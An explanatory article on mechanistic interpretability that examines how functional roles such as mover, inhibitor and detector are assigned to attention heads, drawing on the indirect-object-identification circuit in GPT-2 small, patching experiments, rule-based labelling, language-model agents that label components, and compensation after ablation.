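# Functional roles such as mover, inhibitor and detector as units of explanation in neural networks

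## What are movers, inhibitors and detectors?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but it doesn't produce a description of what each part does. Researchers have to work that out by examining the parts and experimenting on them. When they think they understand a part, they tend to name it after what it does. A *mover* copies information from one place in a text to the place where the network makes its prediction. An *inhibitor* keeps a mover from copying a particular item. A *detector* marks that some condition holds, for example that a word has occurred before.

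Mover, inhibitor and detector are names of roles. A role is what a part contributes to a computation: what it responds to, what it does, and which later part uses the result. A component is a part that the architecture defines before training. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes two ways of matching roles to components. Some researchers split the network into components and ask what each one does, while others start from a set of concepts and look for components that correspond to them. It also warns that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers.

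### The residual stream and the attention head

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier components have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but a component in layer 9 can use a result that a component in layer 2 added. Since the vectors are long and each attention head uses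 only a small part of the space, many results can coexist in the stream without much interference.

A layer contains two sorts of component. An MLP block transforms the stream at one position at a time. An *attention head* reads from the stream at other positions and writes a vector at the current one, and heads are the only components that carry information between tokens. A head forms a *query* vector at the position where it will write, and a *key* vector at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. The head then averages a third set of vectors, the *values*, using those weights, and adds the result to the stream after one further matrix multiplication. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i, and leave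 out normalisation and a constant scaling factor:

attention from i to j: A_ij = softmax over j of (x_i · W_QK x_j)

output at i: h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The query-key matrix W_QK determines which tokens an attention head attends to. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Elhage and colleagues study the two matrices separately, and justify this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the second run computes a linear function of the tokens.

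Earlier heads affect later ones by adding to the stream that later heads read. An earlier head can redirect a later head's attention by changing its query or keys, or alter what the later head carries by changing its values. The inhibitors in the circuit described below act on queries, while the induction head, a well-known copying mechanism, depends on changes to keys.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 3 higher than another's, the first token is e³, or about 20, times as probable.

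### Ablation and patching

A head that attends to names may play no part in predicting them. Researchers test whether the model depends on the head by interfering with it and observing how the output changes.

*Ablation* disables a component by overwriting its output. The simplest version writes zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They instead used the output's mean over a reference set of sentences. The reference set determines what information the ablation removes. Theirs kept the grammar of the test sentences but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice. The mean over such sentences still carries the information that a head writes a name, but not which name it writes or that a name is repeated.

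*Activation patching* replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input and recomputes everything downstream, so it measures the total effect of the change through every route. Wang and colleagues devised *path patching* to test whether a head matters because of what it writes to another particular head. For example, to test whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) affects the output through the query of head 9.9, one first runs the model on the original sentence and on a sentence with different names, saving all the internal values. A third run, on the original sentence, gives 8.6 its output from the altered sentence, freezes every other head at its original output, and records the resulting query of 9.9. A final run on the original sentence overwrites only that query with the recorded value. Any change in the logits has then travelled from 8.6 through the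 query of 9.9.

Researchers can use tools like these to look for a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces much of its behaviour on some task. They test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. The circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely its behaviour then matches that of the whole model.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

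The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name over the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's average probability was 49 per cent, so a third word could sometimes rank first. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model on the paper's own IOI prompts.

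The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or about 18 per cent, in seven classes. Most of these heads matter at only one token position, so their paper counts pairs of a head and a position, which gives its figure of 1.1 per cent.

| Class (name in the 2022 paper) | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | Effect on what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | lets the induction heads find this position |
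| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0, and less cleanly 0.10 | the second "John" | the first "John" | marks the repeat and where the earlier "John" stands |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, and less cleanly 5.8, 5.9 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | marks the same facts by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | the second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
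| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | the names | lowers the logit of the name attended to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | varies from head to head | small, until someone disables the name movers |

The chain begins with detectors. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first one and record its position. The induction heads reach the same result indirectly. At "went", the token after the first "John", the previous token heads have already recorded that "John" came just before. An induction head at the second "John" uses that record to attend to "went". Wang and colleagues tested these descriptions outside the task, on random tokens repeated in the same order. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest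 scores in the model for attending to the previous token, 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. Head 0.10 did not show up on this test. It is in the circuit because of its measured effect on the S-inhibition heads, and it is labeled a duplicate token head because, in ordinary text, it attends to the earlier occurrence when the repeated token is a name.

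The inhibitors come next. They write at the last token, "to", and attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They hardly look at the first "John", yet their output contains its position, which they can only have picked up from what the detectors wrote at the second. What they add to the stream at "to" enters the queries of the movers. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in it: the identity of the repeated name, and the position where it first stood. To do so they patched in inhibitor outputs from sentences built to reverse one signal or scramble the other. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum:

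logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × token signal

Here each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the token signal is 0 when random. The mean error was 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. Position has more than twice as much effect as identity. The position signal seems to encode relative position, since a longer opening to the sentence left the result almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). With both signals reversed, the logit difference fell to −3.16, and the model predicted "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". The movers had not been altered in this experiment, and they attended to "John" and copied it.

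The movers produce the answer. Their average attention to "Mary" is 0.59, and the more a mover attends to a name, the more strongly it writes in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). To test whether movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at each name through a mover's output-value matrix and on to the logits, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative movers have the same attention pattern but write in the direction opposite to the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the prediction less confident, which would reduce the training loss when it is wrong.

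A small example with invented numbers shows how an inhibitor and a mover work together. Suppose a mover gives both names an attention score of 2.0, and ignore all other tokens. The scores are equal, so each name gets 50 per cent of the attention. An inhibitor then changes the mover's query so that the score for "John" drops by 3, to −1.0. The weight on "Mary" becomes e² / (e² + e⁻¹), about 95 per cent, and the weight on "John" falls to about 5 per cent. Suppose also that a name receiving all of the mover's attention would gain 4 points of logit. Then "Mary" gains 3.8 and "John" 0.2, a difference of 3.6, or odds of roughly 37 to 1. Without the inhibitor, each name gains 2.0, so the mover adds no difference between them. The inhibitor favours "Mary" only by reducing the mover's attention to "John", without writing "Mary" itself.

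With all other heads ablated, the circuit reaches 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Removing the four inhibitors from the circuit cuts its logit difference from about 3 to 0.24, and removing only the duplicate token heads cuts it to 0.60. Removing the three name movers lowers it only to 2.11, because other heads partly compensate. Removing both negative movers raises it to 4.07.

If the model finds the answer through this chain, by discarding a repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of "John" in the same place did not reduce performance. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without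 knowing the circuit, and that the inhibitors behave on these sentences in ways their analysis does not cover.

A larger gap is that the account leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed intact in all the tests of the circuit. Ablating every MLP block after the first turned the logit difference negative (−1.1). Nobody had examined the matrices of the duplicate token heads to see how they recognise a repeat. When Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, the worst sets produced a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original effect. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so the circuit does not seem to be missing just one role. *HydraHead* (2026), which proposes a new attention architecture, still calls the analysis the canonical worked example of circuit discovery at the level of heads.

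### The induction head

Elhage and colleagues had earlier found induction heads, which are listed in the table, in small models with two layers and no MLP blocks. In those models the heads continue a sequence that has occurred before, which is a simpler task than helping with indirect objects. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and "D" comes up again later. An induction head at the new "D" attends to the old "urs" and raises the logit for "urs".

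This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one is a previous token head. At each position it writes which token came just before, so the position of "urs" carries the information "preceded by D". The later head forms its keys from that information and its query from the current token. At the new "D" the query matches the key at "urs", so the head attends there and its output-value matrix copies that token. A one-layer model cannot do this because it has no earlier head to prepare the keys. Elhage and colleagues found a lot of copying in one-layer models (10 of the 12 heads in one of them, by a test on the matrices), but those heads copy a token to wherever it is generally plausible, regardless of what it followed last time. Induction heads work even on sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary word order cannot help.

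The later head combines two roles. Its query-key half is a detector, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output-value half is a mover. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the idea to large models. The mechanism is much harder to read from the weights of these models, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a pattern [A][B]…[A], an induction head attends to [B] (prefix matching) and makes [B] more likely (copying). *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses only prefix matching, citing a 2023 result from Bansal and colleagues. When they removed heads in order of copying score, lowest first, the model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removal. Nearly every head seems to contribute some copying, so a high copying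 score does little to single out induction heads.

In the IOI circuit, heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass both tests on random tokens. But in the example they attend to "went", which would be a useless prediction after "John gave a drink to". The circuit uses their output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues say that this function differs from the one originally described, and that they did not investigate how it works. The attention pattern is the usual one, and only the later use of the output differs. If a head's role includes which later part uses its output, the label "induction head" does not specify the role of these heads here.

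### Where the names come from

Researchers were naming parts of neural networks after what they do before they studied circuits in language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and used the name "curve detectors" for a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, finds hints of such neurons in the literature as far back as 2013. The group based its case for the name on the neurons' responses, on how earlier neurons feed into them, and on what later neurons build from them, such as detectors for circles and spirals. As a further check, the group set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation, and the result largely mimicked the original.

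The vocabulary changed meaning somewhat when it was applied to language models. In *Zoom In*, a circuit consists of *features*, meaningful directions in a layer's activity, joined by weights. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads instead of features, and acknowledged that their definition was coarser. Inhibition in the vision work is a property of a single connection, a negative weight by which one neuron makes another less active. The inhibitors in the IOI circuit are four entire heads that reduce attention to a token. The term "mover" draws on Elhage and colleagues' general description of attention, in which every head's fundamental action is to move information. More specifically, a name mover attends to a selected name and raises that name's logit.

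The label "name mover" soon proved too narrow. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model in the same family. About 78 per cent of the most important heads there also serve a task in which the model must name the colour of an object. Since the same head can copy "Mary" in one task and "blue" in another, they wrote simply of mover heads and inhibition heads. Their summary of IOI needs no head numbers. Duplicate or induction heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads write a signal about it, and the signal steers the queries of the mover heads. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, listed the "Mover Head" and the "Duplicate Head" as general kinds, along with the "Retrieval Head", which locates particular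 tokens in a long text, and others.

Functional roles can be defined more or less generally. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) object that names like "name mover" and "S-inhibition" are so closely tied to one component and one task that an automated search cannot use them. They compare the IOI circuit with one that completes three-letter acronyms, where other researchers had found "letter mover heads", and propose just two roles for both: passing information on largely unchanged, and transforming it. A formula assigns the role by measuring how much a component alters the similarities between tokens, whereas earlier work relied on judgement. But this scheme puts inhibitors in the same class as previous token heads, and name movers in the same class as the negative movers that oppose them, so it could not explain why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John". Zheng, He and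 colleagues present the loss of detail as a deliberate trade. The loss seems too great for explaining a particular behaviour. "Mover", "inhibitor" and "detector" seem more useful for that purpose because they are general enough to apply to colours and letters, and specific enough to describe what each step does to the next.

One explanation of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John is a list of 26 heads. Another is a chain of roles, in which a detector marks the repeated name, an inhibitor steers attention away from it and a mover copies the other name. Evidence in the 2022 paper suggests that the same chain can exist in different sets of heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a reduced circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative movers and the less clear-cut detectors but keeps every link of the chain. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the whole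 model's, while the full circuit's gap was 0.46, but the reduced circuit tracked the model less well when they disabled whole classes of heads. GPT-2 Medium also has the chain, in different heads.

Anyone who treats the list as the explanation has to say why such different lists do nearly the same thing. Treating the chain as the explanation requires a way to decide when a head fills one of its links, and the answer may depend on the text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures heads' roles on its own prompts instead of taking them from earlier work, on the grounds that a head's role depends on the inputs it receives.

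## What must be shown before a component is said to fill a role?

The claim that head 9.9 is a mover contains four smaller claims. The first is that the head responds to names in the text. The second is that it copies whichever name it attends to. The third is that it writes a vector that raises the copied name's logit. The fourth is that some later part of the network depends on that vector, and for a mover that part is the output. The other roles in the IOI circuit can be divided into the same kinds of claim, about a condition, an operation, what is written and what depends on it.

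| Role | Responds to | Operation | Writes | Later part that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (duplicate token head) | a token that has occurred before | attends to the earlier copy | the position of the earlier copy | the inhibitors, through their values |
| Inhibitor | the second "John" | carries information from there to the last token | the position and identity of the repeated name | the movers, through their queries |
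| Mover | names in the text | copies the name it attends to | a vector in that name's direction | the logits |

Dropping any of the four requirements would merge roles that work differently. Negative movers attend to the same names as movers but differ in what they write. The induction heads in this circuit differ from textbook ones only in how later parts use their output. A label based on attention alone would not distinguish either pair.

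### Whether a component matters

Ablation can show that a model's behaviour depends on a component, but a mover, an inhibitor and a detector would all pass that test. Wang and colleagues applied a version of it to every head in their circuit. Because some heads duplicate each other's work, they first removed a suitable set of other heads and then measured what the head being tested still contributed. Each head accounted for at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a reason to include it in the circuit but not to call it a mover.

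A model can need a head for a task even if that head does not perform the computation specific to the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, searched three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads whose removal harms performance on one kind of problem more than on others. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, head 23.12 dominated the results for arithmetic. Quirke then removed the head and restored its normal output at only some token positions. Restoring it throughout the question repaired just 2 per cent of the damage, so the model needs the head mainly while producing the answer. Further tests on generated answers showed that the damage was not specific to arithmetic, so the results do not justify calling it an "arithmetic head".

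Researchers can also overlook a head that fills a role, because removing it may cause little damage when later components make up for the loss.

### The evidence for a mover

On average, the movers in GPT-2 small give most of their attention to "Mary". This supports the claim about what they respond to, but the negative movers attend the same way and push the answer in the opposite direction. An average also does not show how often a pattern fails. Tigges and colleagues, in an earlier study of the IOI circuit in Pythia-160M, another small language model, had labelled head 2.6 a previous token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this label on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

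The movers' high copying scores are evidence about their operation and output. The score is how often a name is among the top five tokens when it passes through a head's output-value matrix. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of that matrix for the negative movers and got a score of 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. The test therefore separates heads that promote a name from heads that demote it.

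But the score describes what a head would write if it gave a name all its attention, so a head that never attended to names could score just as well. Wang and colleagues also took the residual stream at each name from just after the first MLP block, while the movers are in layers 9 and 10 and read a stream to which many more components have added. They partly address these problems by measuring the correlation between attention and output on 500 actual IOI sentences. That measurement has a smaller flaw because it omits the normalisation that the model applies before the unembedding matrix, though they report similar results from several attempts to approximate it.

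Wang and colleagues tested whether the output depends on the movers by using path patching to measure each head's *direct effect*. They replaced the head's contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept all other heads as they were. Replacing the movers' contributions lowered the logit difference most, and replacing those of the negative movers raised it most. A direct effect doesn't pass through another attention head, but it can pass through later MLP blocks, whose function the account of the circuit doesn't explain. The measurement gives only the size and sign of the effect, so it can't distinguish a head that writes "Mary" after identifying her as the recipient from one that copies whichever name best matches its query.

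Predictions on suitably chosen new inputs can separate those possibilities. The sentences with an extra mention of "Mary" made the model err more often, as the proposed algorithm implies. But a fault in the detectors, the inhibitors or the movers could have caused those errors, so the result tests the whole chain. Wang and colleagues isolated the movers better by reversing the inhibitors' signals and leaving the movers untouched. The movers then attended to "John" and copied that name. So the movers copy a name that other heads select, and cannot recognise the recipient themselves.

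### The evidence for an inhibitor

An inhibitor acts on the logits through the movers, so it is hard to find by looking at the output. Wang and colleagues instead patched the path from each earlier head into the movers' queries, again using sentences with three unrelated names, and the four inhibitors stood out. When they patched all four at once, the movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

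This establishes that the two groups of heads are connected, but the word "inhibition" implies slightly more than was measured. Attention weights sum to one, so if weight shifts from "John" to "Mary", the inhibitors may have lowered the score for "John", raised the one for "Mary", or both. Only the scores before the softmax would distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues also set aside the movers' keys without an experiment, reasoning that "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably holds little information about the task.

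The evidence about what the inhibitors write is stronger. The position and token signals together account for the entire average difference in the movers' attention between "Mary" and the first "John". Wang and colleagues then traced the position signal back to the detectors by replacing the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with their output on sentences where the position signal was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the inhibitors themselves. Using sentences with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. The detectors therefore pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it is. The inhibitors presumably read the name's identity directly at the second "John", where they attend.

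Even in the best-documented circuit, the four parts of a role do not have equal support, and the least is known about the condition. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the inhibitors' attention patterns. In the sentences with an extra "Mary", the inhibitors attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This would fit a head that responds to any repeated name, but they did not analyse the case. They also had no time to examine the matrices of the duplicate token heads, which are detectors, so they did not confirm from the matrices that these heads copy positions.

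### When a patch looks more specific than it is

Several kinds of evidence can agree and still support the wrong description. Quirke's main example uses problems that ask a model to add to or subtract from a clock time. Removing five selected heads from Qwen lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on any other kind. A simple classifier could read task information from the output of the leading head, 0.0, and restoring that output over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. A researcher might reasonably conclude that head 0.0 carries the instruction to add or subtract.

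If a component signals which operation to perform, moving its output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding. When Quirke tried this, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. But it rose by more, 1.338, in a control that patched in output from a prompt asking for the same operation as the target, which should not have favoured addition. Other candidate answers also became more likely, so the patch had carried over something general about the context. Without the control, the first rise could have been mistaken for evidence of the role.

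More broadly, none of the eight heads or groups of heads that the models needed while processing the prompt passed the transfer test. In five cases the effect was close to zero or negative, and in the other three, control patches had about as much effect as the real patch. A related experiment used part of the output of head 14.15, which carries information about ordering, such as which item in a list is largest. Adding a corresponding signal at a later layer raised the intended answer's log-probability by 0.222, and larger doses had larger effects. But the added signal did not change the top-ranked answer on a set of close cases, and patches between prompts with the same answer had a similar effect. The smooth response to dose therefore does not show that the signal controls the computation.

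Patching a direction within a component's output, instead of the whole output, can also mislead. Quirke cites a 2023 result by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who found that such a patch can change the answer through a dormant pathway that plays no part in the behaviour under study. The patch then works even though the model normally gets its answer some other way.

A failed transfer does not rule out a role, because a head could carry an instruction that the method fails to move. Quirke tested roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 items per type, and does not claim that the undetected signals are absent. Checks on the method gave mixed results. In Qwen, patching in a signal known to encode a task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained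 on addition and subtraction, a similar patch could override the instruction in one training run, while two other runs never developed a signal compact enough to test.

The IOI inhibitors do better on a comparable test. Wang and colleagues moved the heads' outputs between sentences and reversed the model's preference. As controls, they used patches that kept or changed one signal at a time. One reason for the better result may be that the researchers had a specific idea of what the heads write. A pointer to a position is meaningful only in a sentence where it fits, so the other prompt has to suit the claimed output. The claim that a head "is involved in time arithmetic" gives little guidance on how to choose that prompt.

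### How much a label depends on the labelling rule

Detailed tests like these take a long time, and studies that compare many heads usually assign labels by rule. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, whose main concern is whether different circuits carry out the same computation, includes a carefully documented example. It covers all 1,088 heads of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task of copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The rule uses average attention from the position where the model makes its prediction:

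- a *previous token* head gives at least 0.20 of its attention to the token just before;
- an *induction* head gives at least 0.15 to the previous occurrence of the current token;
- a *sink* head gives at least 0.30 to the first position in the text.

The leading value, divided by its threshold, must also exceed the runner-up by a factor of 1.5. Heads without a clear leader are usually labelled *diffuse* if their attention is widely spread. Otherwise they get the leading label if its value passes the threshold.

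Halving or doubling the thresholds changes between 7 and 35 per cent of the labels. When the researchers keep the thresholds fixed and repeat the procedure on a fresh draw of inputs, 77 to 87 per cent of heads get the same label. Conclusions about a population of heads can still hold when many of the individual labels change. In all 25 combinations of model and threshold setting, sink heads are significantly rarer among the heads common to circuits from all conditions. Previous token heads are more common among those heads in all 25 combinations, and significantly so in 20.

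The labels also depend on how "induction" is defined. The rule above describes what the IOI literature calls a duplicate token head, whereas a textbook induction head attends one token further on. Substituting the textbook definition leaves 86.9 per cent of labels unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the two definitions agree on induction, because most heads are sinks or diffuse. About 27 heads carry the induction label under the original rule, while 100 show the textbook pattern. The labels that change correspond to roughly 140 heads, which is more than the number showing the textbook pattern.

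These labels describe only part of a role, namely where a head attends from one position. The study also measures copying, but doesn't use it to assign the labels. Calling a head a "previous token head" in this sense therefore doesn't establish what the head writes or whether any other component uses it.

Labels based on causal experiments can also be too broad. Prakash and colleagues studied a circuit in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that tracks which object is in which box. They labelled 40 heads in the circuit "value fetchers", meaning that the heads retrieve the right object. Haklay and colleagues tested each of these heads on 500 examples, recording how often it attended most to the right object, how often its output favoured a wrong one, and how often replacing its output made the right answer more likely. Some heads did not behave as the label implies, so a label may describe a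 group as a whole without describing every member.

### Language models that assign roles

If labelling takes too much expert time, one option is to give the job to a language model. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and gave it six circuits that other researchers had published. The agent received 20 prompts for each component and could inspect attention, translate a head's output into tokens, and patch activations. It proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and repeated the cycle, averaging 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. A second step grouped components with similar descriptions. GPT-5 then judged which of the published roles each description matched best.

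The agent came fairly close to the published accounts but did not consistently match them. The same was true of a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and had it answer once, so letting the agent experiment brought no consistent gain.

An example run on head 9.9 shows what such a score can miss. The agent tried new verbs, sentences with three people, and companies in place of people. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action by attending to whoever is not acting. This describes what the head ends up doing in ordinary IOI sentences, but it attributes the work of the detectors and inhibitors to the mover. The agent had little chance of discovering this mistake because it analysed each component separately, and its tools measured a head's effect on the final prediction, not on another head. The judge's reference description also made the movers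 responsible for identifying the recipient, so the judge might well have accepted the answer.

A more basic problem is that the model may already be able to recall the answer. When Haklay and colleagues gave Claude only the circuit's name and one example sentence, it listed the movers, inhibitors and induction heads correctly, down to the layer and head numbers. It also listed the three duplicate token heads, but added two wrong ones. GPT-5, the judge, recalled parts of the circuit too, but wrongly named head 7.6 as an inhibitor and described inhibitors as writing directly against the subject's logit. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned recognising the task. It usually avoided the published terms, although the simpler system's final description of head 9.9, for example, contained the phrase "name mover". Haklay and colleagues warn that such recall is easy to overlook without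 a direct test. Claude reported no knowledge of the box-tracking circuit, but could still guess an algorithm much like the published one.

Haklay and colleagues tried to separate the agent's recall from its reasoning by mixing the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on IOI hardly fell until more than 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, then dropped sharply. The drop means the agent used the results. The long plateau before it could mean that the agent was partly relying on memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the scrambled results.

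Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely alter the model's predictions. They swap the query-key matrices and the output-value matrices separately, measure how much the predictions change each time, and average the two results. They then score a grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads are closer to members of their own group than to outsiders. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups score 0.21 and random groups −0.28. For a circuit that names the colours of objects, the published groups score only 0.02. The check tests whether heads are interchangeable but does not show what they do.

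In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the memory problem by avoiding well-known circuits. They took 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, left out two IOI models, and used the program code to label the 163 components. They gave each component a short description and one of five tags (indicator, aggregator, router, mapper or combiner). For example, in a model that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", the indicator is an MLP block that marks each "x", and the aggregator is an attention head that averages the marks.

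The agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. Two language models grade the descriptions, and the lower grade counts.

| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Whole task identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
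| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents look better when judged by their tags than by their descriptions. Qwen chose the right tag for two thirds of the components but scored only 0.25 for explaining what they did. An agent that always answered "mapper" would get 44 per cent of the tags right, because 72 of the 163 components are mappers.

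The agents were weak at testing their hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models nearly always formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but often planned incomplete tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but frequently failed to run them. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, scores fell only modestly, with Claude's tag accuracy dropping from 79 to 73 per cent. The agents could therefore reach most correct labels with a good first guess, so a correct label is weak evidence that the agent established it. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, likewise identified the task as often as the specialised agent on a subset of 31 tasks, but carried out a causal intervention in only 15. In four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

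These small networks are tidier than ordinary language models, so Khan and colleagues also tested a harder case, a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. They used their own interventions to establish what its ten components do, and deliberately kept some whose output looks relevant but barely affects the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a component whose output pointed to the answer for one that helped cause it.

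## What happens to a role when its component is removed?

Wang and colleagues deleted all three movers in GPT-2 small at once, and the logit difference on the IOI task fell by only 5 per cent. The movers are the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, so other parts of the model must have made up for nearly all of the loss. If a list of heads were enough to explain how the model does the task, deleting the most important ones should have broken the behaviour.

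### The backup movers

Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the damaged model to find those parts. Heads that had contributed slightly to the answer before were now its main source. Some inhibitors now raised the logit difference directly. Head 10.7, a negative mover, had lowered the difference in the intact model but now raised it. Wang and colleagues excluded heads that already belonged to another class and kept those with an effect above 2 per cent, a cut-off they call arbitrary. This left the eight backup name movers.

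Despite their name, the backup heads are active in the intact model, and they don't all do the same thing. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to names and copy them much as the movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, which does little to separate the two. Head 11.2 prefers the first "John" and copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes this head as copying that name, but the appendix describes it as writing against the name. Wang and colleagues did not study these differences thoroughly.

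The role of mover survives the deletion of the mover heads only if some other head attends to "Mary" and copies her name instead. A small drop in performance doesn't establish this, because a model can lose less performance than expected for other reasons.

### Measuring repair

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how much that logit dropped when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives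 later layers of information.

Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 wrote more strongly in favour of the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some later MLP blocks, which had been lowering the answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

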